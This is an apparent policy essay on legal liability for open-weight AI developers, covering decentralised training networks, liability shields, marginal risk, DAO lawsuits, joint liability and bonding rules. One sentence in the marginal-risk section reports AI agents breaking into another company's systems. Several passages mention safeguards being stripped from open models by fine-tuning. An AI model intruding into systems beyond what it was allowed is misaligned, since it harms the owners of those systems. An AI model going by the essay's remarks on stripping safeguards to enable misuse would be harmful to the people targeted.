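Large companies train the most capable models, which is a good reason to regulate them first. But they also have the most to lose in court. Revenue is a poor test of which developers need regulating, because a revenue threshold would exempt the groups that damages cannot deter. A rule based on what a model can do would fit Shavell's reasoning better. Computing power is only a rough measure of a model's ability. Teutonic-I, for example, outscored the much larger Covenant-72B on a standard exam.

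### Training without one large data centre

The main practical objection is that regulators may not find out about a training run in time. Many proposals assume that powerful models come from a few large data centres, which governments can find and regulate. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer training methods could undermine that assumption.

Distributed training, in which one organisation uses several sites, still leaves a company to license or prosecute. Fully decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers without a central coordinator, might leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious way to stop the run. If a similar network also ran the finished model, officials could not shut the model down by ordering one data centre to stop.

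Supporters of regulation can reply that the most capable open models still come from identifiable companies, such as Moonshot and Alibaba. The networks' best models have been years behind those. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest computing companies to keep their lead, partly because they can adopt any useful method that the networks invent. They also found that no training system had become fully decentralised by 2025. The start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million from investors, so regulators could identify many of the people involved.

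That may change, since Subnet 3 carried on after the company leading it left. But licensing large companies could still give researchers more time. If only closed models have a dangerous ability at first, researchers can study it and prepare defences before a network produces an open model with the same ability. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene in decentralised AI at all if it stays far enough behind and defences are good enough.

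China is a more immediate problem, because an American licensing law cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the September hearing that China would not pause if the United States did. Liu reports that Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government with such tight control of the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already apply to open models, though Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. If China did require such tests, it could enforce the requirement against Moonshot far more easily than an American court could collect damages from the company.

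## The view that open release should be spared new liability

A rule strict enough to stop a dangerous release may also stop a useful one. Many open developers earn little or nothing from their models, so even a modest legal risk could persuade them not to publish. Some scholars and technology companies therefore oppose new legal burdens on open developers, and some would give them more protection than they have now.

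Several lawmakers in Washington want new liability for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stan reports that Senate negotiators wanted their September draft to impose a duty of care on AI companies.

### Benefits that go to strangers

Suppose a nonprofit lab has trained a model that would be worth $20 million to the public, and the lab would gain nothing from giving it away. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody would use the model to do $10 million of harm, and the lab has enough money to pay. Under strict liability, the lab would expect to pay $1 million in damages, so it would abandon the release. The public would lose $20 million of benefits to avoid $1 million of expected harm.

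A company that kept the same model's weights private might collect $5 million in fees, bear the same expected bill, and still come out $4 million ahead. A rule that treated the two developers identically would therefore stop only the one that gave its model away. Nearly all the benefits of an open release go to people other than the developer, and economists call such benefits externalised.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, included this difference in a model of how developers choose between open and closed release. A closed developer shares revenue with the business that fine-tunes its model. A fully open developer gives up that share and receives only indirect rewards, such as a better reputation. In the example, the lab would publish only if those rewards were worth at least 5 per cent of the public's $20 million.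 Qiu and colleagues also found that even without regulation, developers generally prefer to keep their stronger models closed because these can earn more in fees. Liability would give developers another reason to keep them closed.

A developer with few assets already avoids paying much of the damages it owes. If the collective with $200,000 released the same model, it would expect to lose only $20,000, and its members might accept that to see people use their work. But even a successful defense against a lawsuit could cost more than the group owns. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, warn that individuals and small teams cannot afford litigation, so a blunt liability rule could drive them out and leave the field to large companies.

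### The wider case for open weights

Technology companies made a broader case in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, which increases competition among model makers, cloud companies and chip makers. They say that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses. They add that outside researchers can examine an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways those researchers cannot detect. They also fear that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

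They accept that open weights carry real risks but ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. They never mention liability. Their arguments count against liability only if the threat of lawsuits would make developers withhold weights. A company with money is more likely to do that than a group with almost none.

Gomes reaches a similar conclusion about restrictions. He argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to channels that are harder to monitor, which he calls the open-weight paradox. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools they had banned. The survey is only indirect evidence about open weights, because it concerns workplace rules. Gomes's point about dependence is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and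 only 30 of those offer AI processors, so downloaded models are one of the few ways for many other countries to run AI themselves. However, he does not propose a liability shield, and he treats liability as one of four layers of protection, alongside hardware, software and institutions.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. The essay warns of "digital feudalism" if businesses and public agencies have to rent their most important tools from a few companies.

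Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the processors that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. Open developers such as EleutherAI and Open Athena signed too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that the closed labs warning against open weights also stand to benefit, because their open competitors would face greater scrutiny. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that this scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right that open weights are harder to keep safe.

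*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first 25 signatories. A day later, OpenAI appeared among 32 signatories in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Microsoft later published a longer list of more than 200 names, which includes Google but not Anthropic.

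### A standard of care that open developers cannot meet

Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable developer would have done. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for open weights, any liability rule would probably become strict liability in practice. A closed developer can always take more precautions than an open one. If courts used closed companies' practices as the standard, an open developer would fall short no matter how carefully it had tested its model. The AI Frontiers essay makes the same complaint about the customs that courts and regulators might draw on.

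Whether this happens depends on which benefits courts count. Suppose the nonprofit lab could run its model as a monitored service instead of publishing it. This would cut the chance of $10 million of harm from 10 to 2 per cent, preventing $800,000 of expected harm, but the public would lose uses worth $8 million. Open release would be the better choice, and if Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law can weigh benefits to strangers, a court could say so. A jury might still give more weight to the injured person in court than to thousands of absent users.

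Courts could also judge open developers by the precautions they can take, such as filtering training data and testing the model with its refusal training removed. The AI Frontiers essay accepts that the law could require developers to get an outside evaluation before releasing a frontier model and to explain in writing why they decided to publish it. It mainly opposes uncertain liability and limits on release.

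Ball's second objection is based on a comparison with the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because a technology with so many uses will inevitably have many misuses. He thinks AI is an even clearer case, since almost any harmful act involves some intelligence, and a court could call nearly all such harm foreseeable. But he acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. An open developer that received the same protection without the regulation would be treated more leniently than those industries are.

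Existing law may already favour open developers. Nobel and colleagues note that open licences disclaim liability, and that a developer with no control over its model's later use can argue that it did not legally cause the harm. Publishing weights, which nobody can undo, may therefore carry less legal risk than publishing safety evaluations, which plaintiffs can use as evidence. Nobel and colleagues suggest reversing this by protecting developers who share information needed for audits and penalising reckless distribution of high-risk components.

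### Shields, certificates and subsidies

*Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (Wong, 2025), a study for the think tank R Street, proposes liability shields that vary with a model's risk. Developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, would receive broad protection from claims over other people's misuse. A volunteer lab could probably qualify with an ordinary tutoring model. This protection would weaken deterrence only slightly, because lower-risk models can do little harm. However, someone would have to assign each model to a risk tier, and $200 of fine-tuning could move a model to a different tier.

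Ball would make protection depend on certification. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and a developer could choose to join one and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort over a user's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer that broke the standards could lose its protection. If a private body was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

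Some of these bodies could write separate standards for open models, which would help with the closed-model problem. But Ball designed the scheme for companies that continue to operate. A volunteer lab with staff might manage the audits, but a permissionless network has no organisation to audit unless a company such as Pluralis Research applies on its behalf.

The reward is also worth little to a poor group. If certification required the $500,000 of testing in the earlier worked example and removed all liability, it would be worthwhile only for developers with more than $50 million, the same threshold as under negligence.

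Public subsidies suit such a group better. Wong wants Congress to fund partnerships that check the safety of open models, and to consider tax incentives for start-ups that specialise in this. The collective would need no assets to benefit from publicly funded tests. The government would have to pay the testers or run the tests itself, because a tax break is useless to a group with no taxable income. It would also need to make help conditional on fixing serious problems, because a group with little to lose could ignore bad test results.

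| Alternative | Named volunteer lab | Permissionless network | Anonymous fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded shield | Yes, for a low-risk model | Only if the law protects contributors who have no legal entity | Gains little, because victims already struggle to find the uploader |
| Opt-in certification | Perhaps, if it can afford the audits | Only through a sponsoring company | No |
| Publicly funded testing | Yes | Yes, if somebody submits the model | Yes in principle, but unlikely to ask |

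A subsidy could also make the nonprofit's $20 million release possible. If the government paid a $1 million premium to insure it, the lab would publish the model and victims would get compensation. A shield would lead to the same release but leave victims uncompensated. With a subsidy, however, officials would have to judge whether the model's benefits justified the premium before anyone had used it, and they might judge badly.

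### What a shield would take away

A free tutor for students elsewhere does not compensate a person who loses a business to a cyberattack. Choi rejects the idea that such public benefits excuse carelessness, just as courts rejected charitable immunity. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would also hold open and closed systems to the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Some volunteer labs might qualify, but a network that pays contributors in tokens probably would not.

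*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) starts from the premise that developers and their customers capture most of AI's benefits while third parties bear most of the risk. Defenders of open release deny that the benefits are so concentrated, and they have a good case when anyone can download the model for free, but third parties still bear most of the risk. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules, warning that it would leave a regulatory vacuum. One supporter had defended the moratorium as a way to protect smaller developers from a patchwork of liability laws.

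A blanket shield would mainly change the behaviour of developers that liability deters. The collective in the worked example skips the tests even when it is liable, so a shield would hardly change what it does. But a developer with $100 million, which tests when it is liable, would skip the tests under a shield, adding $6 million of expected harm. Shielding only poor developers would avoid this, but it would give large companies a reason to publish risky models through small affiliates.

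Ball offers a compromise that keeps some of this deterrence, in which the liability shield could end above a set level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. The developer with $100 million would then still face liability for a $1 billion disaster and would still run the tests. In an earlier essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he conceded that liability alone only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme risks aside. If he is right, a shield would take less protection from victims than it does in the simple model, but they would need some other protection in place of liability.

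The average benefit of open models is also a poor reason to protect every release. Suppose 1,000 releases are worth $20 million each, or $20 billion in total, and one of them has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the releases still have a net benefit of $10 billion. Blocking the dangerous one would forgo $20 million in benefits but raise the net benefit to almost $20 billion. A graded shield could allow for this if officials could identify the dangerous model in advance.

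### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release argue that critics often blame a model for harm that would have happened without it. They want the law to consider marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Suppose the chance of a $1 billion disaster is 1 per cent with a release, but would have been 0.9 per cent without it because criminals could use existing tools. The total expected harm is $10 million, but the release adds only $1 million of it. A developer charged for the total would pay ten times the expected harm its release added.

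Tort law's rules on causation already make some allowance for harm that would have happened anyway, but they are hard to apply when several models are interchangeable. If ten groups publish equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully say that withholding its own would have changed nothing, even though withholding all ten would have made a difference.

The baseline can also rise gradually. If ten successive releases each add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the $1 billion disaster, each looks minor compared with the tools before it, but together they add $10 million of expected harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to boiling a frog slowly. A court or regulator could reduce the problem by also limiting total risk.

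How much risk an open release adds also depends on what it is compared with. A closed model with the same knowledge may refuse a criminal's request, so an open model that cannot be made to keep refusing may add a good deal of risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open releases with both existing tools and closed models, but notes that most evaluations do not yet do so systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

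There is still little evidence on how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk as unclear. In August 2025, the AI Frontiers essay found little sign that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk, partly because even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Moonshot AI has published the weights of a model that scores close to leading closed models.

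The marginal-risk argument is fairly strong for models that collectives train themselves, because the best of these have trailed well behind models that anyone can already download. The argument is also plausible for someone who removes the safeguards from Kimi K3, if others could do the same cheaply, though a ready-made version would help criminals who lack the skill. It is much weaker for an image model fine-tuned to depict a particular woman. The base model was already public, but the uploaded variant lets thousands of strangers make sexual images of her without doing the fine-tuning themselves.

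## Whether courts can find and collect from a leaderless group

A liability rule helps a woman whose likeness somebody has built into an image model, or a firm that loses its records to a cyberattack, only if a court can find somebody to pay. No court seems to have decided a damages claim against a group of strangers who trained an open model together. The nearest evidence comes from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members hold blockchain tokens and vote on how to run a program and spend a shared fund. Like the networks that train models on Bittensor, a DAO may have no registered company and many participants who use pseudonyms.

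*Suing a DAO* (Christopher, 2025) examines eleven American lawsuits against DAOs. Where one or two people owned and ran a DAO, plaintiffs could usually serve it by formally delivering the court papers to those people. Larger DAOs were harder to serve, but they often had richer backers.

### Three lawsuits

In 2021 the company bZeroX transferred its crypto-trading software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders hoped the transfer would protect the business from regulators. In September 2022 the agency sued the DAO alone for running an unlawful trading platform.

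The DAO had no office, officers or agent to accept the court papers. The CFTC sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its forum, where it had 112 views within days. The judge approved this method. The CFTC later turned out to know the names of two token holders, the founders of bZeroX, and it served them as well.

In December 2022 the judge held that, on the facts alleged, Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose that a court can treat as one defendant. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued*, he rejected the argument that people who cast different votes at different times had not agreed to act together. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* reports that the CFTC counted as members only the token holders who had voted.

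Nobody came forward to defend the DAO. A lawyer quoted in the Blockworks article *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who did so might establish their own membership and become personally liable. In June 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the CFTC by default in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). It imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned further violations and ordered the website removed. The judgment does not name anyone who must pay if the DAO does not, and there seems to be no public record of the CFTC collecting the money. The founders and their company, by contrast, had agreed to a $250,000 penalty in a separate settlement.

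In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users of the same software alleged negligence, which makes the case closer to a likely AI lawsuit. They said a simple phishing scam had let a thief take $55 million in tokens. The nineteen plaintiffs sued the DAO under both of its names, along with four companies and the two founders. They served the companies and founders but apparently never tried to serve the DAO.

In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego held that the complaint plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. California law treats people who run a business together as partners unless they register it in some other form, according to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*. The court dismissed the claims against two of the companies because the complaint did not allege that they held tokens, helped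 to manage the DAO or shared its profits. The remaining defendants settled that August, apparently on private terms, so the plaintiffs may have received some money without serving the DAO.

The most detailed ruling came in a suit by Andrew Samuels, who lost perhaps $70, by Christopher's figures, on tokens issued by Lido DAO. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to help run the Ethereum blockchain and keeps a share of the rewards, worth roughly $50 million a year. Samuels sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought its tokens, bringing securities claims for himself and other buyers.

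In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Lido did not respond until the judge approved an alternative method of service in June 2024. Token holders then voted to form a company, Dolphin CL, which argued that Lido was only software and that nobody could sue it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people.

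The court also held that three of the investment firms were plausibly partners, because they had taken part in governing the DAO or had announced that they would. It dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged little more than that the firm had bought tokens. The ruling came early in the case and assumed that Samuels's allegations were true. As of early December 2026, no American court seems to have decided after a trial which token holders are partners in a DAO, and there is no sign that anyone has paid Samuels.

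A leaderless group may also find it hard to keep refusing to take part in a lawsuit. In a patent case in New York, MakerDAO wrote to the court that it could not respond to American proceedings, but six lawyers appeared on its behalf later. The plaintiff dropped the case before the court could rule on whether the DAO could be sued.

### From token holders to model builders

These cases suggest that a group cannot escape a lawsuit merely by having no official leader. Many such groups still have powerful insiders. In a suit against Compound, another DAO, the plaintiffs alleged that nine people controlled more than half of its tokens. Courts in other states could reason the same way, since about 80 per cent of American states and territories have a version of the partnership act that California's courts applied, according to Harris Sliwoski's *The DAO of Joint Liability*.

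The limits of membership are less clear. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how a court could separate the large investors from everyone else who holds a vote. He warns that a token buyer could take on almost limitless liability for old debts. In The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*, Miles Jennings of a16z Crypto said that even posting in a forum could be enough. His employer is an arm of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms Samuels sued. The ruling does not go as far as Jennings suggested, and Samuels himself argued that only holders who could meaningfully take part in running Lido were partners.

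A partnership must be a business for profit, so a volunteer lab that gives its models away is probably not one. California law also does not hold members of a nonprofit association liable for its debts merely because they are members. A Bittensor subnet, which pays its participants in tokens, is easier to describe as a business. If a subnet's model caused harm, the most likely partners would be the company that organised the training, as Covenant AI did, and any investors who helped direct it. Someone who only supplied processors in return for tokens would look more like a contractor.

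English courts came close to deciding what scattered developers owe to the people who rely on their code. Tulip Trading, a company linked to the computer scientist Craig Wright, said that it had lost access to bitcoin worth about $4 billion in a hack. It sued Wladimir van der Laan and other Bitcoin developers, many of them abroad, arguing that they had a duty to change the software to restore its access. The High Court thought the claim too weak to go to trial, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* (2023). It said that if a small group really controlled the software, there was a good argument that the group owed duties to the owners of bitcoin.

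In 2024, the year a judge in another case found that Wright had forged documents, Tulip dropped the claim, so no court decided whether the duty exists. Even if Tulip had won, the ruling would have been of limited use to victims of an open model. Tulip's argument depended on the developers still controlling a system that held its property. A developer does not control downloaded weights, and the victim of a cyberattack has not entrusted the developer with anything. The argument would suit a network that kept control of its model, as Pluralis Research hopes to do.

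### What one solvent member would owe

Partners in California are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole debt from any one of them. That partner can then ask the others to contribute, but bears the loss if they cannot pay. Under proportionate liability, each member owes only a share of the damages.

Suppose an investment firm with $300 million owns 5 per cent of a network's tokens, and the other members have almost nothing. The network is about to release the model from the worked example, in which $500,000 of testing cuts the chance of $1 billion of harm by 0.6 percentage points. Under joint and several liability, the firm could lose all $300 million. Testing would cut its expected loss by $1.8 million, so it has good reason to pay for the tests. If the firm owed only 5 per cent of the damages, it could lose $50 million, and testing would cut its expected loss by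 only $300,000, so it would not pay for the tests alone. Victims would collect about $300 million under the first rule and $50 million under the second.

However, the firm might respond to joint and several liability by selling its tokens to somebody poorer. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, raised this objection when proposing that shareholders pay for the harm their companies cause. If any shareholder could owe the full amount, a share would be worth more to a person with few assets than to a rich one, and every shareholder would need to know how wealthy the others were. They therefore preferred liability in proportion to each holding.

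Proportionate liability works less well for a network of token holders. A victim would have to find thousands of them, many anonymous, and suing a small holder would cost more than that holder's share of the damages. Hansmann and Kraakman would generally have held liable whoever owned the shares when the company first learned that claims were likely, so that nobody could escape by selling later. But a model may cause harm years after its release, when everyone who voted to publish it could have sold their tokens. Holding liable those who owned tokens on the release date would put pressure on the people who could still have stopped the release.

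### When some members are insolvent

*Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) shows that how a penalty is divided among a group's members matters if some of them might be unable to pay. Economists used to think that only the total mattered, because members could redistribute it among themselves by contract.

Suppose a company worth $500 million hires a developer whose assets total $200,000 to prepare and release a model, and the total penalty for causing harm is $90 million. If the law puts the whole penalty on the company, testing lowers its expected penalty by $540,000, so it will pay for the $500,000 of tests. If the law puts half on the developer, who can pay only $200,000, the two together would pay only $45.2 million. Testing would then save them about $271,000, so they would skip it. Pommey therefore recommends putting the whole penalty on the party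 that hires the other, at least when that party has most of the bargaining power.

Pommey recommends splitting the penalty nearly equally between two partners who might both be insolvent. Suppose they expect to earn $10 million from a project, have no other money, and face a total penalty of $10 million. If the law charges only one partner, they can agree that the other will keep all the earnings if harm occurs, and the victims will get nothing. If the law charges each partner $5 million, the victims will still get $5 million under that agreement. Joint and several liability would do better, because victims could take the full $10 million from whichever partner had it. But Pommey assumes a regulator that cares only about preventing accidents, so the analysis does not count the useful projects that a heavy penalty would stop.

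A court may be able to take only part of an individual member's wealth. Gilles (2006) argues in *The Judgment-Proof Society* that most Americans are judgment-proof because the law protects their income, homes, trusts and retirement savings, and because bankruptcy can cancel debts. Lawyers therefore rarely sue people without insurance. If each of the ten leaders in the earlier example has $400,000 of their $500,000 in a protected home and pension, a court could take only $1 million of the group's $5 million.

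### Legal forms that shield members

A group can avoid the partnership problem by adopting a legal form that protects its members. Since July 2024, Wyoming has let groups of at least 100 people form a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. The association can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Its members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it or vote, but they remain liable for harm they cause through their own carelessness. A DUNA may earn money and pay people for their work, but it cannot pay dividends.

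This gives victims a clearer defendant but takes away their claim on rich members. In the investment firm example, victims could not collect the firm's $300 million, only what the association owned. Some associations will own a lot. When the token holders of Uniswap, a crypto exchange, voted to adopt a DUNA in 2025, they set aside tokens worth about $16.5 million for taxes and legal defence. But a group that trains models on donated computers may own nothing, and Wyoming does not require it to hold a minimum amount of assets.

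A legislature could offer the liability shield only to groups that carry insurance. California already requires law and accounting firms that operate as limited liability partnerships to have insurance or other security. The federal Volunteer Protection Act lets states require an organisation to provide a secure source of money for victims before its volunteers are protected.

How many groups would accept this offer depends on how much their members could lose without it. In the worked example, testing and $100 million of cover cost $900,000 a release. Members who cared only about average outcomes would pay that much for the shield only if a court could otherwise take more than $100 million from them. People who feared losing everything they owned might pay it even if they had less to lose, but a group with $200,000 and no rich members would ignore the offer. Requiring a smaller policy would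 attract more groups but might not give them a reason to test.

### Proving which model caused the harm

A victim who finds the developer must also show that its model probably contributed to the harm. If a criminal used a company's chatbot, a court can order the company to produce its logs, but a private copy of an open model leaves no such logs. Police who seize the criminal's computer may find the weights on it and match them to a published file, but if the criminals are never caught, their victims will seldom have that evidence.

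A company can lower its expected liability by choosing a riskier kind of release that leaves victims without logs to use as evidence. Suppose a wealthy company could either run a model on its own servers and keep logs, with a 0.2 per cent chance of $1 billion in harm, or publish the weights, with a 0.4 per cent chance of the same harm. Victims could prove their case half the time in the first case, but only one time in ten in the second. If victims who proved their case recovered in full, publishing the weights would double the expected harm from $2 million to $4 million but cut the damages the company could expect to pay from $1 million to $400,000.

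| Type of release | Expected harm | Chance that victims can prove their case | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own servers | $2 million | 50% | $1 million |
| Published weights | $4 million | 10% | $400,000 |

Publishing the weights doubles the expected harm but saves the company $600,000.

A court could reduce this advantage by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A judge might apply the same reasoning to a company that unreasonably chose a form of release that left no records. But the pool's owner in *Haft* was known, whereas a victim of AI misuse may not know which of several models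 was involved.

Ramakrishnan also suggests letting a victim's case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime. This would help victims who could not show what the developer had done wrong, but they would still have to identify the model.

### Dividing damages by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let victims sue without identifying which company had made the product that harmed them. Doctors had given many pregnant women a drug called DES, which caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. About 200 companies had made it, and most daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let a victim sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the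 pills in question. The court later clarified that a company owes only its own share, so victims cannot recover the shares of companies that have disappeared. Courts in many other states have rejected the rule.

Market-share liability, which courts have used to divide damages among makers of the drug DES, fits open models badly. The companies made DES to the same formula, but one model may be able to write a working cyberattack when another cannot. Downloads are also a poor measure of market share, because one person can download a file many times and share copies that no site counts. Even if a court could calculate the shares, the victim could not collect some of them. If an American company had 60 per cent of the market, an unreachable foreign company 30 per cent and an anonymous uploader 10 per cent, the victim of a $10 million attack would collect $6 million.

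Market-share liability could also weaken developers' incentive to test their models. Suppose a solvent developer has 5 per cent of the market and testing its model would prevent $6 million of expected harm. If every developer pays by market share regardless of care, the tests would save this developer only $300,000 in liability, which is less than they cost. A negligence rule would avoid this problem by excusing developers that had taken reasonable care.

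The rule would work best when different people had removed the safeguards from near-identical copies of one model, but those people are often anonymous or poor. A victim might do better to show that every possible copy came from the same base model, which would identify that model's maker even if the victim couldn't tell which copy the criminal used. The court would still have to decide whether the maker was responsible for the changes.

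### Collecting abroad

A victim who sues a foreign developer needs a court with power over the developer and, usually, another court willing to enforce the judgment. In 2024 a federal court in Texas dismissed a case against the founders of Bancor, another DAO, and related companies because they had not deliberately done business in that part of Texas. The CFTC had an easier task against Ooki because the federal statute it used required only a connection with the United States as a whole, while someone who sues for negligence usually has to show a connection with a particular state.

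Enforcement is harder. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes it easier for its members, which include the EU and the UK, to enforce each other's judgments. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, and China has done neither. Even among members, the convention's main rule for injuries would not help much, because it covers a judgment only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a company in Beijing published a model that harmed somebody in Paris, the company could argue that its act took place in China.

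Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments. Until such treaties exist, enforcing a foreign judgment in China is possible but uncertain. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment in a fraud case. Someone harmed by a Moonshot AI model could also sue the company in China, or ask an American court to seize money that American customers owed the company.

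### Which developers courts can reach

| Developer | Can victims find a defendant? | What could they collect? |
|---|---|---|
| Named volunteer or nonprofit lab | Yes | The lab's own assets and any insurance |
| Permissionless network | Usually its organisers and large investors, but few of its contributors | The treasury, and the wealth of anyone a court treats as a partner |
| Lone or anonymous fine-tuner | Only if a hosting site's records or a police investigation identify them | Usually very little |
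| Solvent company abroad | Yes | Assets in the victim's country, and more if a foreign court cooperates |

A victim can sue an unknown uploader as "John Doe" and ask the court to order the hosting site to hand over the account's email and IP addresses. This identifies uploaders who did little to hide, but a careful one will have given the site false details. A ruling that the group is a partnership would not reveal who that person is.

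The law is least settled for permissionless networks. A final judgment in a case like *Samuels* could settle whether investors who help govern a token network must pay its debts. To apply that answer to an AI network, a court would then have to decide whether people who train a model in return for tokens are running a business for profit, and whether a stranger harmed by a downloaded copy can claim against them. If it said yes to both, an investment firm with $300 million at stake would have a strong reason to insist on tests before the network published anything. Otherwise, the firm's money would be safe, and victims could be left to collect from the network's treasury, which might be empty.

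## Whether insurance and bonding rules have made small operators safer

A law requiring insurance or a bond before release would leave victims some money to claim even if a network's treasury is empty. It might also make developers with little money more careful, but no government seems to have tried it with open-weight models, so the evidence comes from oil wells, fuel tanks, cars, nuclear plants and computer security. When small operators have had to prove they were covered, some have become safer, some have left the business and others have carried on without cover.

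### Oil and gas wells in Texas

An oil company should plug a well that has stopped producing, and plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. A small company can avoid the expense by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well for the state. To prevent this, Texas passed a law in June 2001 that required each producer to post a bond before renewing its annual operating licence. Most could pay a surety company to guarantee the money. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* explains that the bond amount depends on how many wells a company has. Under the 2001 law the maximum was $250,000, for companies with 100 wells or more.

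Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the effects of the bonding rule. Starting in March 2002, each firm had to comply in the month its licence came up for renewal. The state had assigned those months, so firms could not choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not yet need them.

The rule drove many small firms out of the industry. About 10 per cent of producers would have left in a normal year, and the rule raised that share by 5 to 7 percentage points. Boomhower's online appendix breaks the departures down by firm size.

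| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, when the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Safety improved sharply after the rule. Departing firms orphaned about three wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24 per cent. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The blowout figure is less certain because it comes from statewide totals, and it shrinks to 51 per cent when Boomhower uses neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

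This came partly from better practice and partly from the worst firms leaving. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers with the poorest environmental records quit, and production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules. Among the smallest 60 per cent of firms, 15.6 per cent of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9 per cent in the years around it. Output from small firms fell by only about 5 per cent once they had bonds.

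Driving small oil operators out of business did fairly little harm in Texas, because a larger company could take over a lease and pump the same oil. But if a volunteer lab abandons a release, other developers might not publish an equivalent model with the same data and documentation.

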